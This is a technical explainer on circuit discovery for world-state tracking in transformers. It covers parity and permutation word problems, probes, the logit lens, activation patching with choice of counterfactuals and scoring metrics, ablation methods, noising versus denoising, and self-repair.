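# Circuit discovery for world-state tracking in transformers

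## What a state is, and what a circuit is

Circuit discovery is a set of methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network carry out a particular computation. A researcher runs the network, replaces the output of one part, measures how much the answer changes, and repeats this for other parts to identify the ones that matter. Those parts and the connections between them form a *circuit*. Researchers have used these methods to study state tracking in transformers, the architecture behind current large language models.

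State tracking means working out the *world state*, which is the situation after all updates so far. Suppose a coin is under the left of three cups, and someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right ones. Finding the coin requires applying the swaps in order. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that evaluating program code, following characters through a long story and replaying chess moves all contain problems of this kind. A language model that does these things well needs some way of computing states, or a method that gives the same answers on the inputs people try.

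### Automata and word problems

The usual mathematical model is the *finite state automaton*. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs, a starting state q₀ and a transition function δ, which takes the current state and the next input and returns the next state:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here σₜ is the input at step t. Parity is the smallest useful example. Each state and each input is either 0 or 1. An input of 1 flips the state, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. Starting from state 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give the states 1, 1, 0, 1. Only the state carries over from step to step. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 and the single input 1 both end in state 1, so the same later inputs produce the same states after either one.

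Parity is also a simple *word problem*. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, and the word problem is to compute the running product of a sequence of its elements. Most experiments use permutations, which are rearrangements of objects. Three objects have six permutations, which make up the group S3; five objects have 120, which make up S5. The order in which permutations are applied matters in both groups. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. A permutation is even if an even number of swaps produces it, and the 60 even permutations of five objects form the group A5.

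Merrill and colleagues compared A5 with two other groups of 60 elements, Z60 (addition modulo 60) and A4 × Z5 (pairs of an even permutation of four objects and a number modulo 5). Since all three have the same number of possible answers, any difference in difficulty must come from the rule for combining elements.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input, and in a word problem each group element is one token. The model keeps a vector, called the *residual stream*, at every token position. This vector initially encodes the token and its position, and each layer adds vectors to it. A layer has two kinds of component.

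*Attention heads* move information between positions. A head uses the residual stream to compute a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including the current one. It takes the inner product of the query with each key and converts the results into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much of each value the head adds to the current position. If all the weights are equal, the head outputs the average of the values at those positions.

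The *MLP layer* works on one position at a time. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) writes its output as a sum over neurons, Σⱼ f(x · kⱼ) vⱼ. Neuron j takes the dot product of the input x with its own vector kⱼ, applies a non-linear function f to get an activation, and adds its output vector vⱼ multiplied by that activation. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the token with the highest score. In a word problem, the candidate answers are the tokens for the possible states.

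### What depth and a scratchpad make possible

An automaton takes n steps to read n inputs, whereas a transformer passes its input through the same number of layers regardless of its length. Whether those layers suffice depends on the group. Complexity theorists have shown that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a network of logic gates can solve at constant depth with polynomially many gates, including gates that test whether at least k of their inputs are on. (Theorists also call these networks circuits, but the term is unrelated to circuit discovery.) The word problems of Z60, A4 × Z5 and S3 lie in TC⁰, as does parity. Those of A5 and S5 are complete for a larger class, NC¹, meaning that every problem in NC¹ reduces to them. A group's word problem is in TC⁰ if the group can be built up in stages from groups in which the order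 of multiplication does not matter, and is NC¹-complete otherwise. A5 is the smallest group that cannot be built this way.

So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer solves the A5 word problem at every length. Most complexity theorists think they do differ, but nobody has proved it. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

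The limit concerns unbounded lengths, and real inputs are finite. A model can multiply neighbouring elements in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, as in (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄), halving the number of factors each round. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* to prove that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the length is enough for any automaton. Their construction needed different weights for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) removed that requirement in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They also showed that, for any given automaton, some transformer with d layers can recognise the strings it accepts up to length 2^((d − 9)/4) + 1. The formula gives 54 symbols for 32 layers and roughly 220,000 for 80.

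They also trained models on A5 and recorded the last position at which accuracy was at least 95%, taking the best of several training runs. Each doubling of that length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their construction. Width helped far less: on their fitted line, making a six-layer model eight times as wide (from 128 to 1,024 dimensions) increases the length from about 9 tokens to about 30.

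A *scratchpad* lets the model write out intermediate states as tokens, which become part of its input. The model then needs to compute only one transition per token, from the state it has just written and the next element, instead of composing the whole sequence at once. For A5, these transitions form a table of 60 × 60 entries. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a scratchpad whose length grows in proportion to the input lets a transformer simulate every automaton, assuming a slight generalisation of the usual normalisation step. Their 2025 paper shows that a transformer with a scratchpad of only logarithmic length remains in TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps let a constant-depth transformer solve whatever a gate network of size T can solve,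 and reports large gains in accuracy on composing permutations.

All of these theorems are about what some setting of the weights can compute, and training may not find that setting. For example, A4 × Z5 is in TC⁰, but the standard transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained on it without a scratchpad failed on longer sequences. For the same reason, the theorems don't show how a trained model that succeeds does the task.

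### Why right answers do not show the method

Parity has two different solutions. A model can update a bit at each input, as the automaton does, or it can count all the ones and take the remainder after division by 2, with no intermediate state. Counting suits a transformer well. Liu and colleagues show that one layer is enough, with an attention head that adds up the inputs and an MLP layer that converts the sum to 0 or 1. They use the term *shortcut* for any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the sequence length.

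The two methods give the same answers on familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues trained small GPT-2-like transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with sequences of length 100, and the best runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind for every finite automaton they tried. When they changed the mix of zeros and ones in the parity task, accuracy fell on sequences whose number of ones had been rare in training. It also dropped sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which does update a state at each step, stayed perfect on the same tests. One would expect this pattern if the MLP layer had memorised which counts are odd. A string of 100 fair coin flips has between 35 and 65 heads about 998 times in 1,000, so training on such strings gives almost no practice with other counts. This evidence is behavioural, however, and although Liu and colleagues looked at some attention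 patterns, they did not claim to have worked out the mechanism.

Low accuracy can mislead too. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a four-layer transformer trained on the 12 even permutations of four objects gave the exact permutation only 24.98% of the time at positions 17 to 100. Those 12 permutations fall into three classes of four, and the model's answer was in the right class 99.96% of the time. It had learned the class and was in effect guessing among the four members. The class depends only on which elements have occurred and how often, so the model could again find it while ignoring order.

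Outside toy groups, the gap between giving correct answers and tracking the state can be wider. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins with an artificial example in which two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Making legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the board.

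Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for routes through Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the models' predicted turns were legal. In a stricter test, they checked whether a model allowed the same continuations after two different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. An automaton would always pass this test, but the models passed between 5% and 50% of the time, depending on their training data. The test is harsh, since a model fails if even one continuation crosses a 1% probability threshold after one route and not the other. But the models also broke down when the researchers forced detours on them. The model trained on random walks, which had the best scores on the stricter tests, handled detours best.

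### Reading a state from the activations

When a model's outputs cannot settle the question, researchers can examine its activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity, such as the current state, from a model's activations, and test on activations it was not trained on. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) stress in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that this does not show that the model uses it.

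A probe can succeed in two ways even if the model doesn't use the state. First, the probe may compute the state itself. For example, given a count of ones, a flexible enough classifier can learn to output parity even if nothing in the model computes it. Restricting the probe to a linear function makes this less likely. Second, a component may write the state into the residual stream without any later component using it, and a linear probe doesn't rule this out. A linear probe on the last layer of the Manhattan models recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases, against 10% for an untrained transformer, yet the same models failed to treat equivalent routes alike. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites that work when warning that probes may wrongly suggest a sound world model. A linear probe can also fail when the state is present, because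 the model may store it in a non-linear form.

The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate activation, or to the output of a single component, to show which tokens' logits that vector raises. Zhang and colleagues used it to measure how much each late MLP layer raises the logit of the correct state, and found that the increase was large. The lens can miss the state in earlier layers, which may hold it in directions that the output matrix does not connect to the state's token. Later layers can also cancel whatever the lens shows. To find out what the model depends on, one has to change an activation and see how the answer changes, for instance by activation patching, which inserts an activation from a run on a different input.

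### Circuits

To identify the parts of a transformer they can intervene on, researchers treat it as a graph whose nodes are the model's components. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, from which later components take their input, so an edge connects each component to every later one that its output can reach. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim carries out a given computation. Some researchers, such as Zhang and colleagues, leave out the edges and define a circuit as a subset of the model's components.

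Researchers also differ on what counts as a node. A model the size of the smaller Manhattan transformer, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has 156 nodes if each head and each whole MLP layer counts as one. Splitting the MLP layers into neurons, 3,072 per layer in the GPT-2 design, adds more than 36,000. Other researchers use learned features, which are directions in activation space that a second network extracts, on the grounds that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Coarse nodes take less computation to test, but a circuit made of whole layers cannot show whether each state has its own neurons.

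Another choice is whether to treat a head as one node across all positions or as a separate node at each token. The second option turns 156 nodes into 1,560 for a ten-token input. It is attractive for state tracking because the question is often how the effect of an early update reaches the last token.

The two solutions to parity have very different circuits when positions and edges are included. The counting circuit is shallow. A head at the last position attends evenly to all the inputs, and an MLP layer at that position then turns the total into odd or even. The circuit that updates the state in a single pass is deeper. The state after the first input passes to the second position, combines there with the second input, and moves on to the third position in a later layer. Both circuits output 1 for the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1.

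## Choosing input pairs and scoring an effect

Running a model only on the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 cannot show which of the two parity circuits it has. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a *clean* input and a *counterfactual* one, which many papers call corrupted, and saves the activations. The researcher then reruns one input with a single component's activation replaced by the one saved from the other input. If the answer moves towards the other input's answer, that component carries something that contributes to the difference between the two answers.

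A patching result is always relative to the pair of inputs, because a component that does the same thing on both has no effect when patched, however much the model depends on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with the politician's name but misses any that only indicate that the answer should be a country.

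### Three changes to a parity problem

Suppose a model solves parity with a scratchpad. Its prompt contains the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 and the first three states, 1, 1, 0. The correct next state is 1. The model could update the last written state, flipping 0 to 1 because the fourth input is 1. It could also ignore the scratchpad and count the three ones in the input. Less obviously, it could start from the second written state and apply the third and fourth inputs. The table shows what each method outputs when one token changes.

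| Prompt | Update the last state | Recount the inputs | Start from the second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a) Fourth input becomes 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Last written state becomes 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (c) First input becomes 0, written states stay the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All the methods need the fourth input, so changing it, as in pair (a), doesn't separate them. Patching with this pair would find the components that carry the fourth input to the answer, which exist whether the model updates or recounts. Pairs (b) and (c) separate updating from recounting. In these pairs, a model that updates changes its answer only when the last written state changes, and a model that recounts does so only when the first input changes.

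Both pairs are needed to identify the model's method. A model that starts from the second written state keeps its answer in pair (b), but so does a model that recounts. In pair (c), the first model keeps its answer and the one that recounts does not.

The model's answers to these prompts already show which tokens it relies on, and patching shows where in the model the information travels. For example, in a model that updates, one can run the counterfactual of pair (b) and look for the activations that bring back the answer 1 when restored to their original values. Pair (c) would be useless for this because the same model gives the same answer to both prompts, which leaves no change to trace.

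The counterfactuals in pairs (b) and (c) have to contain a mistake in the scratchpad. In a correct scratchpad, the last written state is the parity of all the inputs before the new one, so updating and recounting always agree. A model trained only on correct scratchpads has seen no examples where the two disagree, so its answer may partly reflect how it responds to an error. Creating the conflict inside the model doesn't avoid this problem, because patching the embedding of a last state of 1 from a fully correct prompt into the clean run produces exactly the same run as pair (b).

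In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to Python code. They wrote 45 short functions and made two altered versions of each. One version changed a name or comment, such as "even" to "odd", and the other changed the code, such as 0 to 1. The description and the code then implied different outputs. Four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the true output 39.7 percentage points less often on the altered versions, and many of their errors matched the description. Every change kept the number of tokens the same, because patching one position at a time requires the two prompts to line up. Word problems line up automatically if each element is one token, but removing an object from a text often breaks the alignment.

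### Random counterfactuals and matched answers

Many studies put fewer constraints on their pairs. When Zhang and colleagues searched for the circuit a model uses to solve A5 with a scratchpad, they sampled a counterfactual prompt at random and required only that its next state differ from the original's.

In parity, a random pair with different answers differs in either the last written state or the new input, but not both, since two flips would cancel. With uniformly random inputs, each case makes up half of the pairs. The earlier inputs and states usually differ as well. If a late component at the last position has a large effect, it could be carrying the previous state, a count of the inputs or the finished answer.

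Another complication is that, with 60 states and uniform sampling, the last written state and the new element both differ in 58 out of 60 such pairs. If the clean state and element are s and m, and the counterfactual ones are s′ and m′, the correct answers are sm and s′m′. When a researcher patches a component that carries only the previous state, a model that updates should output s′m, which is neither of these answers. A score that compares only sm with s′m′ cannot distinguish this correct update from a model that has broken down. Keeping m the same in both prompts avoids the problem, as does checking the logit of s′m.

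Random pairs are still useful for a first search, or for testing a finished circuit on varied inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploration and a wide range of prompts for confirmation.

Work on arithmetic has used both designs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) paired "226 – 68 =" with random prompts such as "21 + 17 =", which changes the numbers, the operator and the result together. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) varied the numbers and the operator in separate experiments. It also paired questions with equal results, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching between these should have an effect at components that carry the numbers, but not at components that carry only the result.

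In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, the MLP layers around layer 20 had a large effect at the last token when the result changed and a much smaller one when it stayed the same. The pattern for attention was similar in both cases. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention brings the numbers to the last token and that these MLP layers contribute the result.

The same test works for parity. The inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 with written states 1, 1, 1 also lead to a next state of 1. The last written state and the fourth input differ from those in the original prompt, but the answer is the same and the scratchpad is correct. Patching between these two prompts should therefore reveal a component that carries the last state, but not one that carries only the next state.

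### Noise or another valid token

Some researchers add random noise to the embedding of the original token instead of choosing a counterfactual one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing the token with another of the same kind. One of their tests used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found a circuit for this task in which attention heads called *name movers* work at the last position and copy the name they attend to.

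On 500 clean sentences, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" made "John" the correct answer, and the heads kept their usual pattern with the two names swapped. With noise on the second "John", they spread their attention, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". The noise removed the information about which name came twice, but it also disturbed how the name movers work.

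This affects what patching finds. Another group of heads determines where the name movers attend. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the token and then restored those heads' clean values, the model's preference for the correct name recovered completely, with a score of 1.04 (1 is full recovery). When they added noise instead, the same restoration reached only 0.49, probably because other damage from the noise still reached the name movers. Noise makes activations *off-distribution*, meaning unlike any the model produces on normal inputs, so an effect measured on them may be poor evidence of what a component normally does. Under noise, one early head even appeared to work against the correct answer, though on clean sentences it helps by detecting the repeated name.

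The bias doesn't always go in the same direction. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise gave the middle MLP layers a peak effect two to five times as high as replacement did. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence on off-distribution behaviour tentative, but they recommend replacement wherever it is possible. Replacement is always possible in a word problem, because any other group element is a valid token. Adding noise to a parity input would produce a vector that is neither 0 nor 1, so no next state would be correct.

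The choice of which token to replace also mattered. Replacing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers. Replacing the first "John" and "Mary" with random names revealed all three when the effect was scored by logit difference, but it revealed none of the heads that direct them.

### Relative change in probability

A patch usually shifts the answer only part of the way, so researchers need a score for the size of the shift. The one that Zhang and colleagues used originated with Stolfo and colleagues and reached them through Nikankin and colleagues. It applies to a clean run that receives one counterfactual activation. Let q be the clean answer and q′ the counterfactual one, with P for probabilities before the patch and P* for probabilities after it:

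E = ½ [ (P*(q′) − P(q′)) / P(q′) + (P(q) − P*(q)) / P*(q) ]

The first term is the rise in the counterfactual answer's probability divided by its starting value. The second is the fall in the clean answer's probability divided by its final value. Suppose a patch raises P(q′) from 0.001 to 0.60 and lowers P(q) from 0.98 to 0.30. The terms are 599 and 2.27, with a mean of about 301. If P(q′) had started at 0.10 and P(q) at 0.88, the same final probabilities would give a mean of about 3.5.

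A patch that doesn't change the model's answer can score even higher. If P(q′) rises from 0.00001 to 0.01 while P(q) falls from 0.98 to 0.97, the score is about 500, even though the model still gives the clean answer almost every time.

Zhang and Nanda saw this happen when they applied the score to GPT-J. It produced an extremely sharp peak across the MLP layers, which they traced to the tiny probability in the first denominator. The score can still pick out the right components, since Stolfo and colleagues found effects in the same places when they repeated their analysis with differences in log probability. The safer reading is that a high score can help locate a component, but the size of the score is a poor measure of how much that component contributes.

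The score is also asymmetric. Each term is a ratio minus one, so it can rise without limit but cannot fall below −1. A patch that scores −1 on nine prompts and 301 on the tenth averages about 29, even though it pushed the answer in the opposite direction on nine of them.

### Logit difference

Many researchers prefer to work with logits. Let L be the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer. Li and colleagues, like Zhang and Nanda, run the counterfactual input, restore a clean activation in it, and compute the *normalised logit difference*:

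N = (L_patched − L_counterfactual) / (L_clean − L_counterfactual)

If L is 6 in the clean run, −6 in the counterfactual run and 3 after the patch, N is 9/12, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did not change L, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits suit the way a transformer works, because whatever a component adds to the residual stream changes the logits by a roughly fixed amount. The same change in a logit can have very different effects on the probability. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

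Probability can also hide components that work against the clean answer. In a two-state task with L at −6, the clean answer has a probability of only 0.0025, so no patch can lower it by more than that. GPT-2 small has two heads known to oppose the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second name, they missed one of these heads using probability but found both using the logit difference.

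Its main weakness is that it ignores all other tokens and doesn't show which of the two logits moved. A patch that removes the model's preference (L = 0) scores 0.5 in the example above, even though it restores no information about the state. Looking at the two logits separately can help catch this.

Normalising creates a new problem when L hardly differs between the clean and counterfactual runs. If the difference is only 0.05, a patch that moves L by 0.04 scores 0.8. This could easily happen with pair (c) in a model that updates. Abdelsalam and colleagues, who used a similar score, guarded against this by repeating their analysis without the runs where the difference was below 0.1.

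### KL divergence

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares all the output probabilities. For the clean distribution P_clean and another distribution P, it is the sum over all tokens x

D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σₓ P_clean(x) log [ P_clean(x) / P(x) ]

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal. The effect of a patch is the divergence of the counterfactual run from the clean run, minus the divergence that remains after the patch. Researchers also use KL divergence to score whole circuits.

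Because the calculation includes every token, it can detect a shift towards a third state that the logit difference would miss. However, it doesn't show which token gained, and it includes changes unrelated to the state.

The next table compares the scores on three possible outcomes of a patch. In each case, L is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the counterfactual run, and both runs put all their probability on the tokens 0 and 1. The probability column gives the gain in the clean answer's probability. The KL column gives the effect as a share of the counterfactual run's divergence. The relative score uses its formula with q and q′ swapped, because here the patch restores the clean answer.

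| After the patch | Normalised logit difference | Gain in probability | KL, as a share | Relative-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L is 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 202 |
| 0 and 1 are equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 101 |
| All 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are equally likely | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.81 | about 25,000 |

The top row shows *saturation*. Probability and KL divergence barely change once the clean answer is well ahead, so the patch appears to have restored nearly everything even though a quarter of the logit difference is still missing. In the middle row, the KL score is high even though the model gives the two states equal probability. The bottom row shows a model that no longer works. KL divergence penalises this heavily, but the relative-probability score reaches its highest value because the probability in its second denominator has become tiny. The scores fail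 in different ways, so it is worth computing several, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise. They trust the logit difference most when the scores conflict.

### Effects that disappear in the average

Researchers usually average an effect over many prompts, which can make opposite effects cancel. For example, a parity model might have a head that adds 2 to the logit of whichever state the model wrote last. This helps when the new input is 0, because the state stays the same, and hurts when the new input is 1. If the pairs change only the last written state, with L at 6 and −6 as before, restoring the head's clean output shifts L by 4. The score is +0.33 when the new input is 0 and −0.33 when it is 1. Over a balanced set of prompts the average is zero, so the head seems to do nothing. Averaging separately for each value of the new input would reveal the effect.

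Li and colleagues describe a related problem for permutations. They change only the first permutation in a sequence, which may or may not change the parity of the final one (whether it is even or odd). Suppose a model computes parity early and works out the rest of the answer separately. Some patches would then restore the clean answer completely when the final permutations of the clean and changed sequences have the same parity, and fail when they don't. The average score over all pairs would be about 0.5, the same as if each patch had restored half of the answer.

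## Ablating and patching components to test necessity

With input pairs and a score chosen, activation patching is a loop over the model's components:

1. Run the model on both inputs and store every component's output at every position.
2. Run one of the two inputs again. At one component and one position, overwrite the output with the value stored from the other run.
3. Let all later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
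4. Score how far the answer has moved.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other components and positions, then repeat everything for more input pairs.

Because of step 3, the effect of a patch spreads. Replacing a head's output at the third token changes what every later layer receives at that token and what later heads move from it to other positions. The score therefore measures the component's *total effect*, including any changes it causes through later components. Its *direct effect* is the part that goes straight to the logits. Researchers isolate it by holding all later components at their original values.

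Patching each head and MLP layer separately at each position takes 1,560 reruns for one pair of ten-token inputs if the model has 156 of these components, and 156,000 for a hundred pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with larger pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position. With 12 layers, that takes 120 reruns per pair, and one can then look more closely where patching had an effect.

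*Ablation* uses the same loop, but the replacement value carries no information about the current input. There are several such values to choose from, and they can give very different results.

### What to put in a component's place

Suppose a single number a inside a parity model holds the state. It is 0 for state 0 and 2 for state 1, and later layers convert it into a logit difference of 6(a − 1) in favour of state 1. The model then gives the correct state a probability close to 1 in both cases. If the two states are equally common, a model without this number can do no better than give each state a probability of one half. The KL divergence between the full model's predictions and an even split is 0.68 nats, close to the ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats in one bit of information.

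*Zero ablation* sets a to 0. In this model, 0 represents state 0, so the ablated model always outputs 0 with full confidence. Half of its outputs are still correct, but the average divergence is 3.0. *Resample ablation* replaces a with its value from a randomly chosen input. The average divergence is again 3.0, because half of the copied values represent the wrong state.

*Mean ablation* sets a to its average, 1, which produces an even split and the expected 0.68. However, a is never 1 in normal use, so the result depends on how later layers respond to that value. If they thresholded a at 0.5, the mean would count as state 1, and mean ablation would do as much damage as zero ablation.

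*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects that ablation can combine. Ablation deletes the information a component carried about the input, and it can also *spoof* the rest of the model by inserting false information. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or the inserted value may conflict with information from other components, which can make later activations incoherent.

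Their method, *optimal ablation*, replaces the component's output with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = arg minₐ E[ loss(M with the component set to a, M) ]

The loss compares the ablated model's predictions with those of the full model M, averaged over the task's inputs. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant a*, because a random replacement's loss is an average over the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. Any extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

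The comparison uses GPT-2 small and the task of predicting who receives an object. The table covers single attention heads and MLP layers. The last column gives the rank correlation with *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces a component's value with the one it has when the names in the sentence are swapped for random others.

| Ablation | Median loss, as a multiple of the loss under optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
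|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, about eight ninths of the loss under zero ablation came from inserting the zero. Counterfactual ablation did much better because the altered sentence changes only the names.

That advantage is hard to reproduce in a word problem. Random names leave the sentence without a single right answer, but any sequence of group elements leads to a definite state. In the parity example, patching in a value from an input in the opposite state would give a divergence of 6.0, almost nine times the divergence from not knowing the state.

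The choice of replacement can also affect where the important components seem to be. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 XL with factual prompts. They removed the subject of the sentence, then restored attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. When they removed the subject with noise, the best five layers recovered 20.2% of the correct answer's probability, and windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. When they used trained constants instead, the best five layers recovered 42.6%, and the windows centred on those middle layers recovered 1.7% on average.

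Mean ablation also requires choosing which inputs to average over, because the mean keeps whatever those inputs have in common. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used mean ablation to find the circuit for the indirect-object task. They avoided replacing outputs with zeros because later components may depend on a component's average output as a constant offset, and because zeros gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the task's own sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs.

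The same choice arises in a word problem. Averaging over all sequences deletes both the previous state and the new element, while averaging over sequences that share the new element deletes only the previous state.

Optimal ablation is attractive when there is no neutral counterfactual, but it requires a training run for every component or group. It also gives the smallest loss that ablation could cause, which may be well below the loss from any value the component normally produces. For whole circuits, changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

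### Needed, or enough to restore the answer

Step 2 of the procedure can rerun either the clean or the counterfactual input. *Noising* puts a counterfactual activation into the clean run. If the model no longer gives the clean answer, it needed the clean activation. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into the counterfactual run. If the clean answer returns, that activation was enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments are not symmetric.

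Suppose two heads, h1 and h2, both output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. The table shows the final output for three ways a model might combine their outputs.

| Output | Clean run | Clean run with h1 set to 0 | Counterfactual run | Counterfactual run with h1 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(h1, h2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(h1, h2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (h1 + h2)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

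If the output is the maximum of the two heads' contributions, restoring either head recovers the answer but removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who used only noising would dismiss both. If the output is the minimum, removing either head destroys the answer but restoring one has no effect, so using only denoising would miss them. Noising and denoising agree only when the heads' contributions are additive.

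*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The minimum is a counterexample, because restoring h1 leaves the output at 0 even though h1 carries half of what the model needs.

State updates have this structure when the previous state and the new element both differ between the two inputs. In A5, restoring only the component that carries the clean state combines that state with the counterfactual element, which gives neither input's answer. Noising the same component removes the clean answer, so noising detects the component. Zhang and colleagues used noising to search for an A5 circuit, a choice that suits their random pairs for this reason. Denoising would work better with pairs that differ only in the state or only in the element.

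A parity model with a scratchpad could instead behave like the maximum. One part might update the last written state while another recounts the inputs, and either could produce the answer alone. The two methods agree on every correct scratchpad, so the model's normal answers would not reveal that it has both, and noising just one part would have no effect.

Denoising also tends to favour late components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. With random words as the counterfactual, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects both words and the head's output. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. In the extreme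 case, restoring the final residual stream at the last token always restores the answer, so doing this doesn't show how the model computed it.

### Removing components together

These experiments test necessity only in a limited sense. A component counts as necessary if replacing its output with a particular value, on particular inputs, changes the answer while every other component remains available. In the maximum example, neither head is necessary in this sense, and removing both together is the only way to show that the model needs at least one of them.

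Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small. They could knock out any single MLP layer except the first, and the model still did the indirect-object task well. When they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, it could no longer do the task. Someone who tested the layers only one at a time might have concluded that eleven of the twelve were irrelevant.

Testing every combination of components is impossible in practice. A model with 156 components has 12,090 pairs, 620,620 triples, and 2¹⁵⁶ subsets in total. Researchers therefore group components by criteria such as similar attention patterns or adjacent layers. Li and colleagues patch all positions up to a given token at once.

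Results from ablating larger groups are also harder to interpret. Each extra replacement is another chance for spoofing, and removing enough of any model will break it. Removing a different group of about the same size, or one that does about the same damage, is a useful control.

### Self-repair

Redundancy can be hard to spot because some components seem to become useful only after others are removed. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads with a direct effect on the answer and called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these closely resembled ordinary name movers. Two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

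Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards models that can work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

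McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at the last token with values from 15 other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, when they ablated the attention layer at depth 18, the attention layer at depth 20 partly compensated. When they ablated layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit on average.

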